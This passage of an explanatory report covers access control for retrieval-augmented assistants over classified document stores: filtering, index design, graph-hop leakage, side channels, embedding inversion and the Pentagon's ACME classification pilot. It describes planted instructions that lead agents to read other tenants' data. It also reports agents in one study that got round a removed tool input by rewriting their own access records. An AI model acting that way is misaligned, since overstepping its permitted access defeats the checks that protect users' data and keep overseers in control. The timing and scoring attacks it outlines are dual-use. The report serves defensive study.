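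In Liu's tests on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories, checking access before ranking kept forbidden items out of all 200,000 contexts. With no access check, forbidden items entered 82% of contexts, but this is a somewhat weak baseline because few people would propose having no check. Checking before ranking also improved search quality. The assistant placed five items in each context, and the check raised the share of relevant, permitted items it found by 30 percentage points. Without the check, forbidden items took places that permitted ones could have filled, and the gap widened as Liu added more facts about other people.

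A system can disclose restricted information before it retrieves any document. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper about assistants that query databases, gives the example of an ambiguous name. If Kim asks about "the northern convoy" and two convoys match, the assistant may ask which one Kim means. Listing both names could reveal the existence of a convoy that Kim is not cleared to know about. The paper therefore puts the policy check outside the language model and before the system offers a choice of candidates.

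### Making the database enforce the rule

Pre-filtering can still fail if every programmer has to remember to apply it. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of storing the same 50,000 documents, which belonged to 20 tenants. In the first, the application searched a table of embeddings, looked up each document's details in another table, and merged the results. In the second, a single database query handled both similarity and permissions. Over 1,000 queries, the first leaked another tenant's documents in two queries (0.2%), and the second leaked none.

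The 0.2% leak rate depends on which bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate in the application's filter, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. They also imitated a separate vector database with tables in PostgreSQL, an ordinary relational database, instead of running an actual one. The zero leak rate is more informative because it comes from the design. The database never returned a forbidden row, so the application had none to leak.

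Even so, the sample query in their paper has the tenant condition written into it, and a programmer could leave that out of the next query. PostgreSQL's row-level security prevents this by attaching the condition to the table, so it applies to every query from an ordinary account. By default it exempts the table's owner, so an assistant should never connect as the owner. Liu and colleagues report that *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) also prevented retrieval across tenants by enforcing permissions in the database.

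*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens when somebody tries to bypass an access check in the database or in the application. If the database enforces the rule, the application's account has permission to read only filtered views, and a query to an underlying table returns an error. If a module in the application applies the rule instead, code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's rows. The application module is easier to install because nobody has to alter the database, and the system that Baig and colleagues measured used this approach.

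Database enforcement was also fast in Budigi and Sirigiri's test. With tenant and category conditions, the median query took 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 for the split arrangement. Searches with no conditions took about the same time in both. Budigi and Sirigiri warn that 50,000 documents is small, and they recommend combining their design with specialised vector databases for collections of hundreds of millions. They don't report how many of the relevant permitted documents each query found. A database can scan its vector index first and discard forbidden rows afterwards, which protects the data but may leave the user with few results.

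A database can't enforce a missing label. In another part of their test, Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels. A system that treated unlabeled documents as open then admitted 12.5% of the documents it should have refused. A system that treated them as closed admitted none, and its score for answering ordinary questions fell only slightly. When they made labels wrong instead of missing, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through again. Refusing by default doesn't help with wrong labels because the software can't recognise them.

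### What filtering costs

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure the cost of a shared index with an inflation factor:

λ = ⌈chunks in the index ÷ chunks in it that the user may read⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. By dominance alone, Kim may read 9,000 of the 10,000 chunks, so λ is 1.11 rounded up to 2. If the agency also enforces need-to-know, and Kim's task requires only 500 of the chunks, λ is 20. In a store like this one, need-to-know causes most of the extra searching because it excludes far more chunks than clearances and compartments do.

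The simplest form of post-filtering fetches the ten closest chunks and removes the forbidden ones. If the 500 readable chunks are evenly spread among the rest, each result has a 95% chance of being forbidden, and the chance that all ten are forbidden is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 60% of the time, then, Kim would get nothing, even though the store holds 500 chunks that Kim may read. On average, half a chunk would survive the filter. Fetching λ times as many results, 200 in this case, would raise the average to ten. The search would still return fewer than ten permitted chunks a little under half the time, so a careful system keeps fetching until it has enough.

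The extra work is larger than it might seem, because an approximate search examines more chunks than it returns. HNSW, a widely used type of index, links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one embedding and moves to closer and closer ones, while keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Han and colleagues put the typical length of the list at five to ten times the number of results, and they model the cost as

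cost = *a* log *n* + *b s* + *c*

where *n* is the size of the index, *s* is the length of the candidate list, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that they estimate from timings. For ten results, *s* might be 100. When the user can read only part of the index, the search has to multiply *s* by λ to find as many permitted results. For Kim that means 2,000 candidates, a fifth of the whole index. With a larger λ, it could be quicker to compare the question with every chunk.

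All of this assumes that readable chunks are evenly spread, but often they aren't. Agencies tend to give people access to documents about their own work, which is also what people tend to ask about. If Kim asks about the port, most of the nearest chunks may well be among the 500 that Kim can read, so post-filtering would lose very little.

Post-filtering can also do worse than an average such as λ suggests. Suppose Kim asks about a shipping company that is the main subject of the ALDER-BIRCH compartment, and 300 ALDER-BIRCH chunks are closer to the question than anything Kim may read. Fetching 200 results would then return none that Kim can use. To find out whether post-filtering is adequate, an agency would therefore have to test it with real questions from people with narrow access.

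Checking during the search is one way to reduce the waste. But forbidden chunks may be the only links between permitted ones, so a search that skips them can get stuck. Han and colleagues describe two existing methods that solve this by adding links. ACORN gives each chunk a longer list of neighbours, so that the permitted chunks stay connected, and Filtered-DiskANN adds links between chunks that have the same label. Both methods work for arbitrary conditions, such as the colour or price of a product. Han and colleagues think access rules warrant a more specialised method, because organisations have fairly few roles and the documents those roles can read overlap a lot.

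### Dividing the index

The paper's own method, VEDA, first divides the chunks into blocks, grouping chunks that exactly the same roles may read. Suppose that of 1,000 chunks, 400 are for a ports team only, 300 are for a shipping team only, and 300 are for both. Each team has to search its own block and the shared block, and the system stores each chunk once.

VEDA then improves the arrangement with two operations. A copy duplicates the shared block in the ports block. The ports team can then search one index of 700 chunks, all of which it may read, but the system stores 1,300 chunks instead of 1,000. A merge moves the shared block into the ports block. This takes no extra storage, but the shipping team must search an index of 700 chunks of which it may read only 300, so its λ for that index is 3 and the software has to filter its results. VEDA repeatedly chooses the operation that saves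 the most search time for the storage it uses, until it reaches a limit set by the administrator or no further operation would help.

At query time, VEDA first searches the indexes that the user may read in full, which gives it ten permitted results early on. It then searches the mixed indexes and lengthens the candidate list there only if they seem to contain something closer than the tenth result so far. It scans very small blocks from end to end because this is faster than using HNSW.

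In tests on three datasets with several storage limits, where each query came from a single role, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier method that builds indexes for common filters, and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, which also divides data by role. VEDA took 77 to 1,339 seconds to plan how to divide a standard set of a million vectors. Another version, EffVEDA, took two to four seconds and searched almost as fast. Han and colleagues also found that one shared index with post-filtering takes less computation for users who can read a large part of the data, so a director with access to nearly everything would gain little from VEDA.

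VEDA has the same weakness as ordinary role-based access control. By design, it lets a user read a chunk if they hold any one of its roles, whereas a compartmented label requires them to hold all its compartments. If an engineer entered ALDER and BIRCH as two roles on the 1,000 ALDER-BIRCH chunks, VEDA would give Kim all 1,000 because Kim has ALDER.

An agency could avoid this by grouping chunks by their exact label. The example store would have three indexes, one each for Secret, Top Secret ALDER and Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH. For each question, the search service would find the labels that the user's entitlement dominates, take the ten closest chunks from each of those indexes and keep the best ten overall. Apart from the usual approximation errors, searching the indexes separately wouldn't miss any of the ten best chunks, because each of them is also among the ten best in its own index. Kim's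 search would use two indexes and Ortiz's would use three. Neither search would include a chunk whose label the user's entitlement doesn't dominate, and the agency would store each chunk only once.

The drawback is the number of labels. If the store contains 500 combinations of level and compartments, someone with very broad access might need 500 searches per question. Many of those indexes would probably be small enough to scan directly, but the time for 500 searches still adds up. The code that chooses the indexes also becomes critical, since a mistake there could open a whole index to the wrong person.

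Exact labels don't settle need-to-know, but VEDA's rule suits it because a reader has to belong to only one of a document's need-to-know groups. An agency could divide the store by exact label first, then use VEDA's blocks within each label for the need-to-know groups. Han and colleagues' speed results wouldn't carry over directly, because each question would involve more indexes than in their experiments.

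### Following links in a graph

A correct access check on the vector search doesn't protect documents that the system can reach another way. Some RAG systems, often called hybrid, combine vector search with a knowledge graph like the one Los Alamos has been building for Terrier. These systems find a few relevant chunks, pick out the names in them, and follow links from those names to other chunks.

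Suppose a Secret chunk that Kim may read mentions a shipping company. The graph has a node for the company, with links to every chunk that mentions it, including an ALDER-BIRCH one. The software can go from the Secret chunk to the company and then to the ALDER-BIRCH chunk in two steps, or hops. If it checks access only during the original search, the forbidden chunk ends up in Kim's context, even though Kim broke no rules and the vector search worked correctly.

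The main test in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) used 1,000 synthetic documents from four tenants and 500 queries. Vector search with pre-filtering put no forbidden items in the context. When Thornton added the graph without a second access check, forbidden items appeared in the context for 95% of queries. Thornton's figures imply an average of roughly 16 to 19 forbidden items per query, out of about 110 items in total.

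Synthetic documents might share more names than real ones, so Thornton repeated the test on two real collections. The rate was 69.5% for 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, treated as belonging to five departments, and 8.5% for the annual reports of 20 companies. The leak depends on how densely names connect the documents. Colleagues at one company often mention the same people and projects, whereas separate companies have less in common. An intelligence agency's reports on a single region would probably be closer to the emails.

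All of this happened without an attack. An attacker who can add documents could make it worse by planting 10 to 20 chunks that mention names from both sides of a boundary, creating new links across that boundary.

Thornton's remedy is to check access at every hop, before the software adds a node to the context or continues through it. This reduced the measured leakage to zero for all three collections and all the planted chunks, and it took very little extra time. However, the experiments measured forbidden items in the context and didn't test whether a model would repeat them. Nodes for people, companies and other shared names had no tenant label, so Thornton didn't count them as leaks even when they entered the context along with some of their relationships. That may be reasonable for business software, but relationships in a classified graph can themselves be secret.

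One solution would be to give each link the label of the chunk it comes from. The software would then follow a link only if the user's entitlement dominates its label, so Kim couldn't reach a name that occurs only in ALDER-BIRCH chunks. This wouldn't stop several harmless links from adding up to something more sensitive, which is the compilation problem again.

The check at every hop also depends on accurate labels. Thornton assumes that the system assigns them and that people who upload documents can't choose them. Thornton found no leakage with up to 5% of labels randomly wrong, while Liu and colleagues describe the defence as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong. Thornton's result is somewhat surprising, because a forbidden chunk with a permissive label should pass any check. It may depend on which labels happened to be wrong. An agency shouldn't treat 5% as a safe error rate, since in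 a store the size of Terrier's it would mean more than 100,000 mislabeled documents.

### Whose access the system checks

A well-placed check is still useless if it checks the wrong person's access. Newer assistants work as agents, so the model decides when to search and fills in the search request. Suppose the search tool takes a question and a list of compartments to search. If the service accepts the list without checking it, the model can obtain ALDER-BIRCH chunks for Kim by including BIRCH in the list. It might do so by mistake, or because a file it has read contains an instruction to.

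The usual precaution is to let the model name a compartment and then verify that the user has access to it. Baig and colleagues tested this precaution in hotel software, where each hotel is a tenant and some users manage several. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41, the model received a plausible reason to look up a hotel other than the one the user was working on, and the tool accepted a hotel number that the service then validated. The model tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of these 41 trials and succeeded every time.

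Validation didn't help because the user had access to both hotels, so the service correctly approved each request. This kind of check limits the model to everything the user may read. That may be enough for a user with narrow access, but if a user manages fifty hotels, one misleading instruction could expose all fifty.

Baig and colleagues call the model in this position a "stochastic deputy", after the confused deputy, an older security problem in which an attacker tricks a program into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. An ordinary program's code fixes its choice of tenant, but a language model's choice depends on all the text in its context, some of which an outsider may have written. Testing cannot prove that the model will always choose correctly.

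Their solution removes the tool's input for the hotel. The service instead takes the user's access from a signed credential that the login system issues, so the model has no way to request another hotel's data. A proxy also strips any other identity claims from the request.

The signature was essential. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got around the missing input by rewriting the record of which hotels they could access, because the test setup let them write to it. Removing the compartment list from the search tool achieves very little if an agent can edit Kim's entitlement.

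During development, Baig and colleagues also found a problem with how their software read credentials. It accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary ones, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. Once access was specified as a set of hotels instead of a single number, one way of writing the database condition also made queries 57 times slower. Baig and colleagues recovered most of the speed by restructuring the condition where the data had a suitable index.

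A signed entitlement is not enough to enforce need-to-know for Ortiz, who may read everything in the example store. While Ortiz is writing a Secret memo, a planted instruction could make the assistant search for ALDER-BIRCH material. Ortiz has the right compartments, but the memo doesn't need the material, and including it would raise the memo's label. The credential could also include Ortiz's current task, so that the service would search only documents for that task. The task would have to come from an assignment record or from Ortiz's own selection at the start of the session, because a planted instruction could change a task that the model inferred from the conversation.

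*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. An accountable authority writes a policy that combines the user's role with a relationship condition, and a gate between the assistant and the document store applies it. The gate never reads the text of the request, so the wording can't change its decision, but it also can't check whether the question relates to the user's work.

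## What a shared index can reveal about forbidden documents

PostgreSQL's row-level security stops a carelessly written query from returning rows that the user isn't allowed to read. But the database may still find and process those rows before hiding them, and a user can sometimes detect that processing. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, used this to recover nearly a million hidden Social Security numbers from a test database that never returned a forbidden row.

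They also attacked Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two closely related text search engines with a similar feature called document-level security. The weakness in all three products is post-filtering.

### Response times in PostgreSQL

Suppose Kim can query a table of shipments directly, but may not read its only row about a company called Norvane (an invented name). When Kim searches for Norvane, PostgreSQL uses an index to find the row, applies the access policy and returns nothing. If the table had no such row, PostgreSQL would also return nothing, but it would finish sooner because it would have no row to check. The response time is roughly

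time = time to find matching rows + (number of matching rows × time to check one)

The number of matching rows includes hidden ones, so a slower empty reply tells Kim that a hidden row exists.

PostgreSQL can prevent this by applying the policy before the user's conditions, but then it often can't use an index and has to read the whole table. So it makes an exception for simple operations that can't expose a value through an error message, such as testing whether one value equals or exceeds another. The exception makes ordinary searches fast, but it also creates the timing difference.

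Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison had already used this difference in 2023 to confirm guesses, one value at a time. Espiritu and Cash tested whole ranges of values, then kept halving the ranges that contained something. About 30 correct yes-or-no answers can identify one of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Queries that combine several conditions then show which values belong to the same person.

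The test table had a million patient records, and each doctor could read only the records of one clinic's patients. Logged in as a doctor, the researchers recovered 99.99% of the Social Security numbers in about two and a half hours. This took 40.4 million queries, or about 40 per number, whereas trying every possible number would have taken two billion. In another test, they started with lists of the Social Security numbers, postcodes and ages in 100,000 rows and matched them without error in a little over an hour.

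The accuracy of a single timing test depended on the access policy and on how busy the server was. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| How the policy finds the doctor's clinic | Repetitions | Quiet server | Server at 95% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks it up in another table | 1 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Looks it up in another table | 8 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Reads it from the session settings | 1 | 72.7% | 50.5% |
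| Reads it from the session settings | 8 | 95.6% | 60.2% |

A slower policy is easier to time, and compartment and need-to-know rules may well involve several lookups, which would put them closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

Distance gave little protection, since a single test was still right 99.8% of the time with the attacker about 3,000 km from a quiet server. Encrypting the disk didn't help either, because the database decrypts rows when it loads them into memory. The experiment favoured the attacker in one way, because all the data fitted in memory. A larger database would have to read from disk, making response times less regular.

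### Relevance scores in text search

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch leak through the scores they use to rank documents. A keyword search gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. In these two products, the weight of a word is

weight = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of documents in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word. Both numbers include documents that the user may not read.

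Suppose Kim's store holds 10,000 chunks, and only one that Kim can read mentions Norvane. If no other chunk mentions it, the word's weight is 8.80. If 50 ALDER-BIRCH chunks also mention it, the weight is 5.27. Kim sees the same single result in both cases, but its score is about 40% lower in the second.

Büttcher and Clarke described this leak in 2005, and later researchers found it in GitHub's search. The leak could only confirm a word the attacker had already thought of. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete removes this limit. When a query ends in part of a word, its score also depends on which words in the whole index could complete that part. An attacker can therefore discover an unknown word one letter at a time. Some indexes built for autocomplete also store sequences of up to four words, and an attacker who recovers these can roughly reconstruct the text by joining sequences that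 overlap.

Espiritu and Cash recovered every indexed sequence of one to four words from 1,000 Enron emails without error, using 31.8 million queries over six hours. When they also tried to reassemble the text of ten emails, it had gaps but kept most of its meaning, and one passage included a login name and password.

They describe these results as a best case for the attacker, because the index didn't change during the attack and the attacker could see scores and add documents. An agency could remove at least one of those conditions, for instance by hiding scores from users.

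Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to the three projects in January 2026. Elastic, which makes Elasticsearch, considered the findings a low priority, and the other two sent basic acknowledgements. An agency that uses these products should therefore plan to deal with the leaks itself.

### From direct queries to a chat window

The attacks are strongest when the attacker can write database queries. In a typical RAG system, a user types a question and the search service writes the query. Espiritu and Cash left to future work the question of whether reconstruction is possible through such an interface.

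This would certainly be harder for Kim, who can't choose exact ranges and usually can't see scores. The model also takes seconds to write an answer, and this time varies enough to hide most small differences in search time. At one question every ten seconds, 31.8 million queries would take about ten years. But finding a single hidden value may take fewer than a hundred queries, so limiting the number of questions protects the whole collection much better than it protects any one fact.

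Extra features can undo much of this protection. An assistant may offer filters for dates and names, display relevance scores, or report how long each search took. If it is an agent that writes its own database queries, a user may be able to dictate them almost word for word. An attacker who takes over the application that connects to the database also gets nearly direct access.

In vector search, unlike keyword search, a hidden chunk can't change a visible chunk's score, because the cosine similarity between a question and a chunk depends only on their two embeddings. Many RAG systems use both kinds of search, though, so hidden chunks can still affect the keyword scores of visible ones.

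Hidden chunks can reduce the number of results from a vector search if the system removes them after the search, which is called post-filtering. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper about withholding newly added documents, states that a post-filtering system that fetches α times as many chunks as it needs returns too few exactly when more than 1 − 1/α of them are hidden. For example, a system that fetches 20 chunks to supply ten returns too few when more than half are hidden. If Kim gets only three sources on a subject with plenty of readable material, Kim can infer that there is also a lot of hidden material on it.

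A vector index may also compare questions with hidden chunks. In *Beyond Output Filtering*, Culatana and Li (2026) studied deleted items in FAISS, a widely used library for vector search. FAISS made 1,535,152 comparisons both with and without its built-in filter, because it compared questions with the deleted items and then left them out of the results. Culatana and Li conclude that a user who sees only results and scores can't exploit this, but they didn't consider a user who measures how long searches take.

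Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) did measure search time in *Ghost Vectors*, and found that removing items completely, rather than hiding them, shortened a search from 34.8 to 33.3 microseconds. They call this a side channel, but a 1.5-microsecond difference would be extremely hard to detect through a chat window. Neither paper tested whether someone with direct access to a vector index could use timing to recover hidden text, as Espiritu and Cash did with PostgreSQL.

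### Keeping hidden documents out of the search

Separate indexes remove these channels entirely, according to Espiritu and Cash, though they cost more to run. The search never touches the forbidden chunks, so they can't affect its results, scores or speed.

PostgreSQL offers a less drastic fix for simple policies. Espiritu and Cash sorted each index by clinic first, then by the value that doctors search for, and rewrote the policy so that the database could use this order. Searches then stayed within the doctor's own clinic, and the timing test did no better than guessing. With only one of these changes, the test was still 100% accurate, so an agency should measure the result rather than assume that a sensible-looking configuration works.

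The same approach could work for compartments, using the exact label in place of the clinic. It wouldn't suit rules that depend on complicated facts about each document, and it would slow down administrators who search everything.

For text search, the engine should count only documents that the user may read. Each chunk has exactly one label, so the engine could keep a separate word count for each label and add up the counts for the labels that the user may access. For Norvane, Kim's count would be 1 and Ortiz's would be 51. The engine also needs to limit autocomplete to words in documents that the user may read. Otherwise, the list of possible completions would still affect scores, even if the word counts came from an unrelated public collection.

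*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes another proposed defence, which is to add random noise to relevance scores so that no single document affects the results much. But noise makes search results worse, and users can pool what they learn. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, calculates that the combined leakage grows with the square root of the number of accounts. A higher privacy limit means weaker protection, and ten accounts with a limit of 1 each would have a combined limit of about 3.2.

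These leaks strengthen the case for giving each exact label its own index. Need-to-know groups within one label could reasonably share an index, because any leak would stay among people already cleared for that level and those compartments. Such a leak would still violate need-to-know, but it would be less serious than a leak across labels.

### Embeddings are sensitive too

Software can often turn an embedding, which is a list of numbers, back into text. Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, vec2text, in 2023. One model generates a draft of the text from the embedding. A second model then compares the draft's embedding with the original and revises the draft, usually several times. In their best test, this method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

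*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial embedding models. Ignoring capitalization, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For Mistral's model, the rates were 31.6% and 18.5%. Code was harder to recover.

These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health prompts often used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". A chunk of several hundred words would be much harder to recover exactly. But a single name or place can compromise an intelligence report, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names and places were recovered. An agency should give each embedding the same label as its chunk and protect the index files as carefully as the documents.

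Encrypting the embeddings helps, but it doesn't hide everything. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) examines encrypted search from the perspective of a server operator who sees only which record numbers each query returns. Records that repeatedly appear together are probably about similar subjects, so the operator can start to sort them by subject.

Other designers have tried to build access control into the embeddings. In one version, each compartment has a secret rotation *R*, which a trusted server applies to its chunks and to questions from authorised users. Rotating a question *q* and a chunk *c* together doesn't change their similarity:

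(*Rq*) · (*Rc*) = *q* · *c*

If the question and the chunk are rotated differently, their similarity is usually close to zero, typically about 0.05 above or below it for embeddings of 384 numbers. Chunks from other compartments therefore rank far below those from the user's own.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested several schemes of this type. They worked very well as access control. No search returned a chunk from another policy, whereas without protection about 86% of results were unauthorised. Retrieval quality hardly changed.

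The schemes were much worse at keeping the embeddings secret. An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the original search results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could forge questions for a policy they had no access to. The attacker would need the database operator's help to get these pairs, which is a demanding assumption.

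The operator needed no pairs to sort the embeddings by policy. Nouyep and colleagues did this almost perfectly with an ordinary clustering program. This works because embeddings from one model tend to point in roughly the same direction, and each policy's transformation changes that direction differently. An outside operator could use the sorted embeddings to estimate roughly how much material each of an agency's compartments contains. These transformation schemes might be a useful extra layer, but they can't replace encryption or an ordinary access check.

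### Deleted and reclassified documents

Deleting a document from a vector index may only hide it. Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into ChromaDB, the database Livermore uses for its project collections, and deleted 500 through the normal interface. Searches no longer returned them, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings, almost unchanged, from the index file. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. A third database, Weaviate, took up slightly more disk space after the deletion. This suggests it kept the embeddings too, but the researchers couldn't read its files to confirm this.

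They then used vec2text on embeddings of 98 deleted biographies and recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these may have been lucky guesses. In a stricter test on 50 records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the remaining data, they recovered identifying details from nine. The standard tool recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes, but it did better after they trained it on medical text. Liu and colleagues point out that a low score like the standard tool's reflects a weak attack and doesn't show that the defence is strong.

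Suppose somebody loads a Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH report onto a Secret network by mistake. Deleting the report stops searches from returning it, but its embeddings may stay on disks maintained by people with only Secret clearances. The agency needs to rebuild the index from the documents that belong there. It also has to find every backup made while the report was in the store, along with any extracted text, summaries, cached answers and logs derived from it.

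Reclassification is easier when the network is allowed to hold the material. If officials move a report from ALDER to ALDER-BIRCH, the system has to update the label on every chunk before the next search. With separate indexes, it should also move the chunks to the ALDER-BIRCH index and rebuild the ALDER one. Otherwise the old embeddings remain in a file that serves people without BIRCH approval.

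In Culatana and Li's tests, rebuilding the index also stopped FAISS from examining deleted items and gave the most accurate search results of the methods they compared. However, rebuilding takes longer than hiding a few items, and a large index may have to go offline while it is rebuilt.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 items. Unencrypted copies made earlier would still be readable, so backups remain a problem, as they do with rebuilding. An agency could instead encrypt each document's embeddings from the start with a separate key. Destroying that key later would also make the document's backups unreadable, but the agency would have a very large number of keys to manage.

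### When existence is the secret

Sometimes the existence of a document is as sensitive as its contents. If the ALDER-BIRCH compartment contains a report on Norvane, the government is evidently interested in the company, and Norvane might change its behaviour if it found out. Obama's executive order allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is classified.

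The wording of a refusal can reveal that forbidden documents exist. If the assistant replies "You may not see documents about this", Kim learns directly what Espiritu and Cash had to infer from response times. Kim could ask about one shipping company after another and note which questions the assistant refuses.

"Nothing found" hides the report but may mislead Kim, who may then repeat the work or tell a commander that the government knows nothing about Norvane. A better reply might be "I found nothing on this that you can read. Other material may or may not exist." The assistant must use exactly the same words when there is no other material, or the wording will reveal whether any exists. Where a steward has made a document discoverable, the assistant can show its title and a contact instead. Software should choose between these replies based on the document's label, because a model could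 only make that choice if it were told that the document exists.

A reply of "I don't know" also isn't evidence that access control worked. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, included 5,475 requests for facts that the person asking shouldn't have received. The assistants disclosed the fact in 23% of cases. Of the 4,202 other replies, 71.5% amounted to "I don't know" and only 0.7% were refusals based on permission. Mostly, the assistants had failed to find the fact, so a better search would have made them leak more.

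Someone who has a copy of a document may be able to find out whether it is in the store. *E-MIA* (2026) does this in ordinary chat by asking about details that the assistant could hardly get right without the document. The method depends on the document's text reaching the model, so a working access check should prevent it for documents the user is not allowed to read.

An agency can test whether the assistant reveals the existence of forbidden documents by running it twice with Kim's entitlement, once on the full store and once on a copy without the ALDER-BIRCH chunks. Kim should get the same sources, suggested topics and error messages both times, and response times should follow the same pattern. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Models often word the same answer differently, so it is better to compare the text that enters the context than the finished answers. With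 one shared approximate index, even that text may differ slightly, because removing chunks changes the links that the search follows. With a separate index for each label, Kim's searches would use identical files in both runs.

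## The Pentagon's automated classification pilot and models that judge access

Every access check described so far compares a user's entitlement with a document's label, so a wrong label produces a wrong decision even when the software works correctly. The US Department of Defense has relied on people to choose and apply these labels. In October 2026 it ordered a trial of AI for this work, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME).

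### The ACME pilot

Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, launched the pilot with a memo on 5 October. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) described the memo two days later, after DefenseScoop reviewed it. Feinberg wants an "initial small-scale deployment" within six months, by early April 2027. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the pilot as its executive agent. If it succeeds, ACME will eventually become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which classify information for the first time.

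It isn't clear whether ACME, as a "reference", would only store officials' decisions for others to look up or would also propose decisions. Obama's executive order reserves original classification for designated officials, so presumably an official would still have to approve each one. The order, which GovInfo publishes, allows classification only if disclosure could cause "identifiable or describable damage" and the information belongs to a listed category, such as military operations or intelligence sources. A model could probably pick the category, but judging the damage may take knowledge of plans and adversaries that the document doesn't contain.

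Derivative classification decisions outnumber original ones by hundreds to one, so a single wrong entry in even a simple lookup service could put wrong markings on hundreds of documents. Corrections would also be easier, provided each document recorded the entry its marking came from.

ACME seems to be at an early stage. According to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force asked vendors on 28 August for an AI-assisted system to manage classification from end to end, and gave them one week to reply. Yet just over five weeks later, Feinberg's memo described ACME as a suite of tools the Air Force had already created. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. According to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), the department was rolling the system out by 24 November.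 This was presumably the start of the trial, since it came only seven weeks after the memo.

Feinberg argues that the present procedures produce incorrect classifications, trap data in "stovepipes" and delay the release of information, which erodes public trust. In the August notice, the Air Force complained that hundreds of original classifiers were using fairly archaic programs, with high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also put the department's backlog at roughly 140 million pages of paper. At two minutes per page and 1,800 hours a year, one reviewer would need about 2,600 years to get through it. Software could read the pages much faster, but someone would have to scan them first.

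Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed with much of this when he spoke to DefenseScoop. He thought automation could reduce both over- and under-classification, and that most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he warned that AI might also misclassify information faster than people do, and that a sensitive item might be shared before anyone caught the mistake. Allies could receive more material sooner, and an adversary might steal it from an ally with weaker security. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

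A short pilot will have trouble establishing whether ACME's labels are right. In 2006 the Army told its classifiers that the descriptions of damage that define the three classification levels "are subjective" (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). One competent official can therefore label a report Secret and another label it Top Secret, which leaves no undisputed answer to score ACME against. Evaluators could have several officials label the same documents independently, then check whether ACME disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other.

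### What a wrong label does

Suppose someone writes a report on Norvane, the shipping company, and forgets to add the BIRCH marking. The report enters the index as Top Secret ALDER. When Kim asks about Norvane, Kim's entitlement dominates that label, so the search returns the report and the assistant summarises it. The log records an ordinary permitted access, so an auditor looking for violations would find none.

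The error then spreads, because the assistant copies its source's label, Top Secret ALDER, onto its answer, and Kim can send that answer to anyone with ALDER approval. If Kim saves it to the store, it becomes a second mislabeled document. Correcting the original report won't correct the saved answer unless the system recorded which chunks went into it. Kim probably won't notice the mistake, because people without BIRCH approval generally don't know what BIRCH covers. Ortiz might notice, but only after happening to read the report.

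Suppose a cautious author marks a Secret inspection report on Kim's port as Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH. Kim asks about the port, gets nothing from the report, and may spend a week rediscovering its findings. The Information Security Oversight Office's implementing rules include a procedure for challenging classifications, but Kim can't challenge the label on a document Kim has never seen.

Ortiz can read the inspection, but any answer that draws on it also becomes Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, so Ortiz can't forward it to Kim. Suppose 5% of the chunks Ortiz uses carry an unnecessary BIRCH marking, and each answer draws on ten chunks. If the errors are independent, about 40% of the answers that Ortiz should be able to share with Kim will include at least one such chunk (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and become unshareable. Combining labels this way is correct, but it makes over-classification much more harmful than it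 was when people read one document at a time.

One wrong label is enough to expose the Norvane report, so it is little reassurance that nothing leaked in Thornton's test when 5% of labels were randomly wrong. Software can also ignore a correct label, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did with confidential emails.

### Portion markings and chunks

Authors mark each paragraph of a classified document, usually with a short code at the start, such as "(S)" for Secret, and also mark the document as a whole. An index of chunks can use either marking, and the choice greatly affects what Kim can find.

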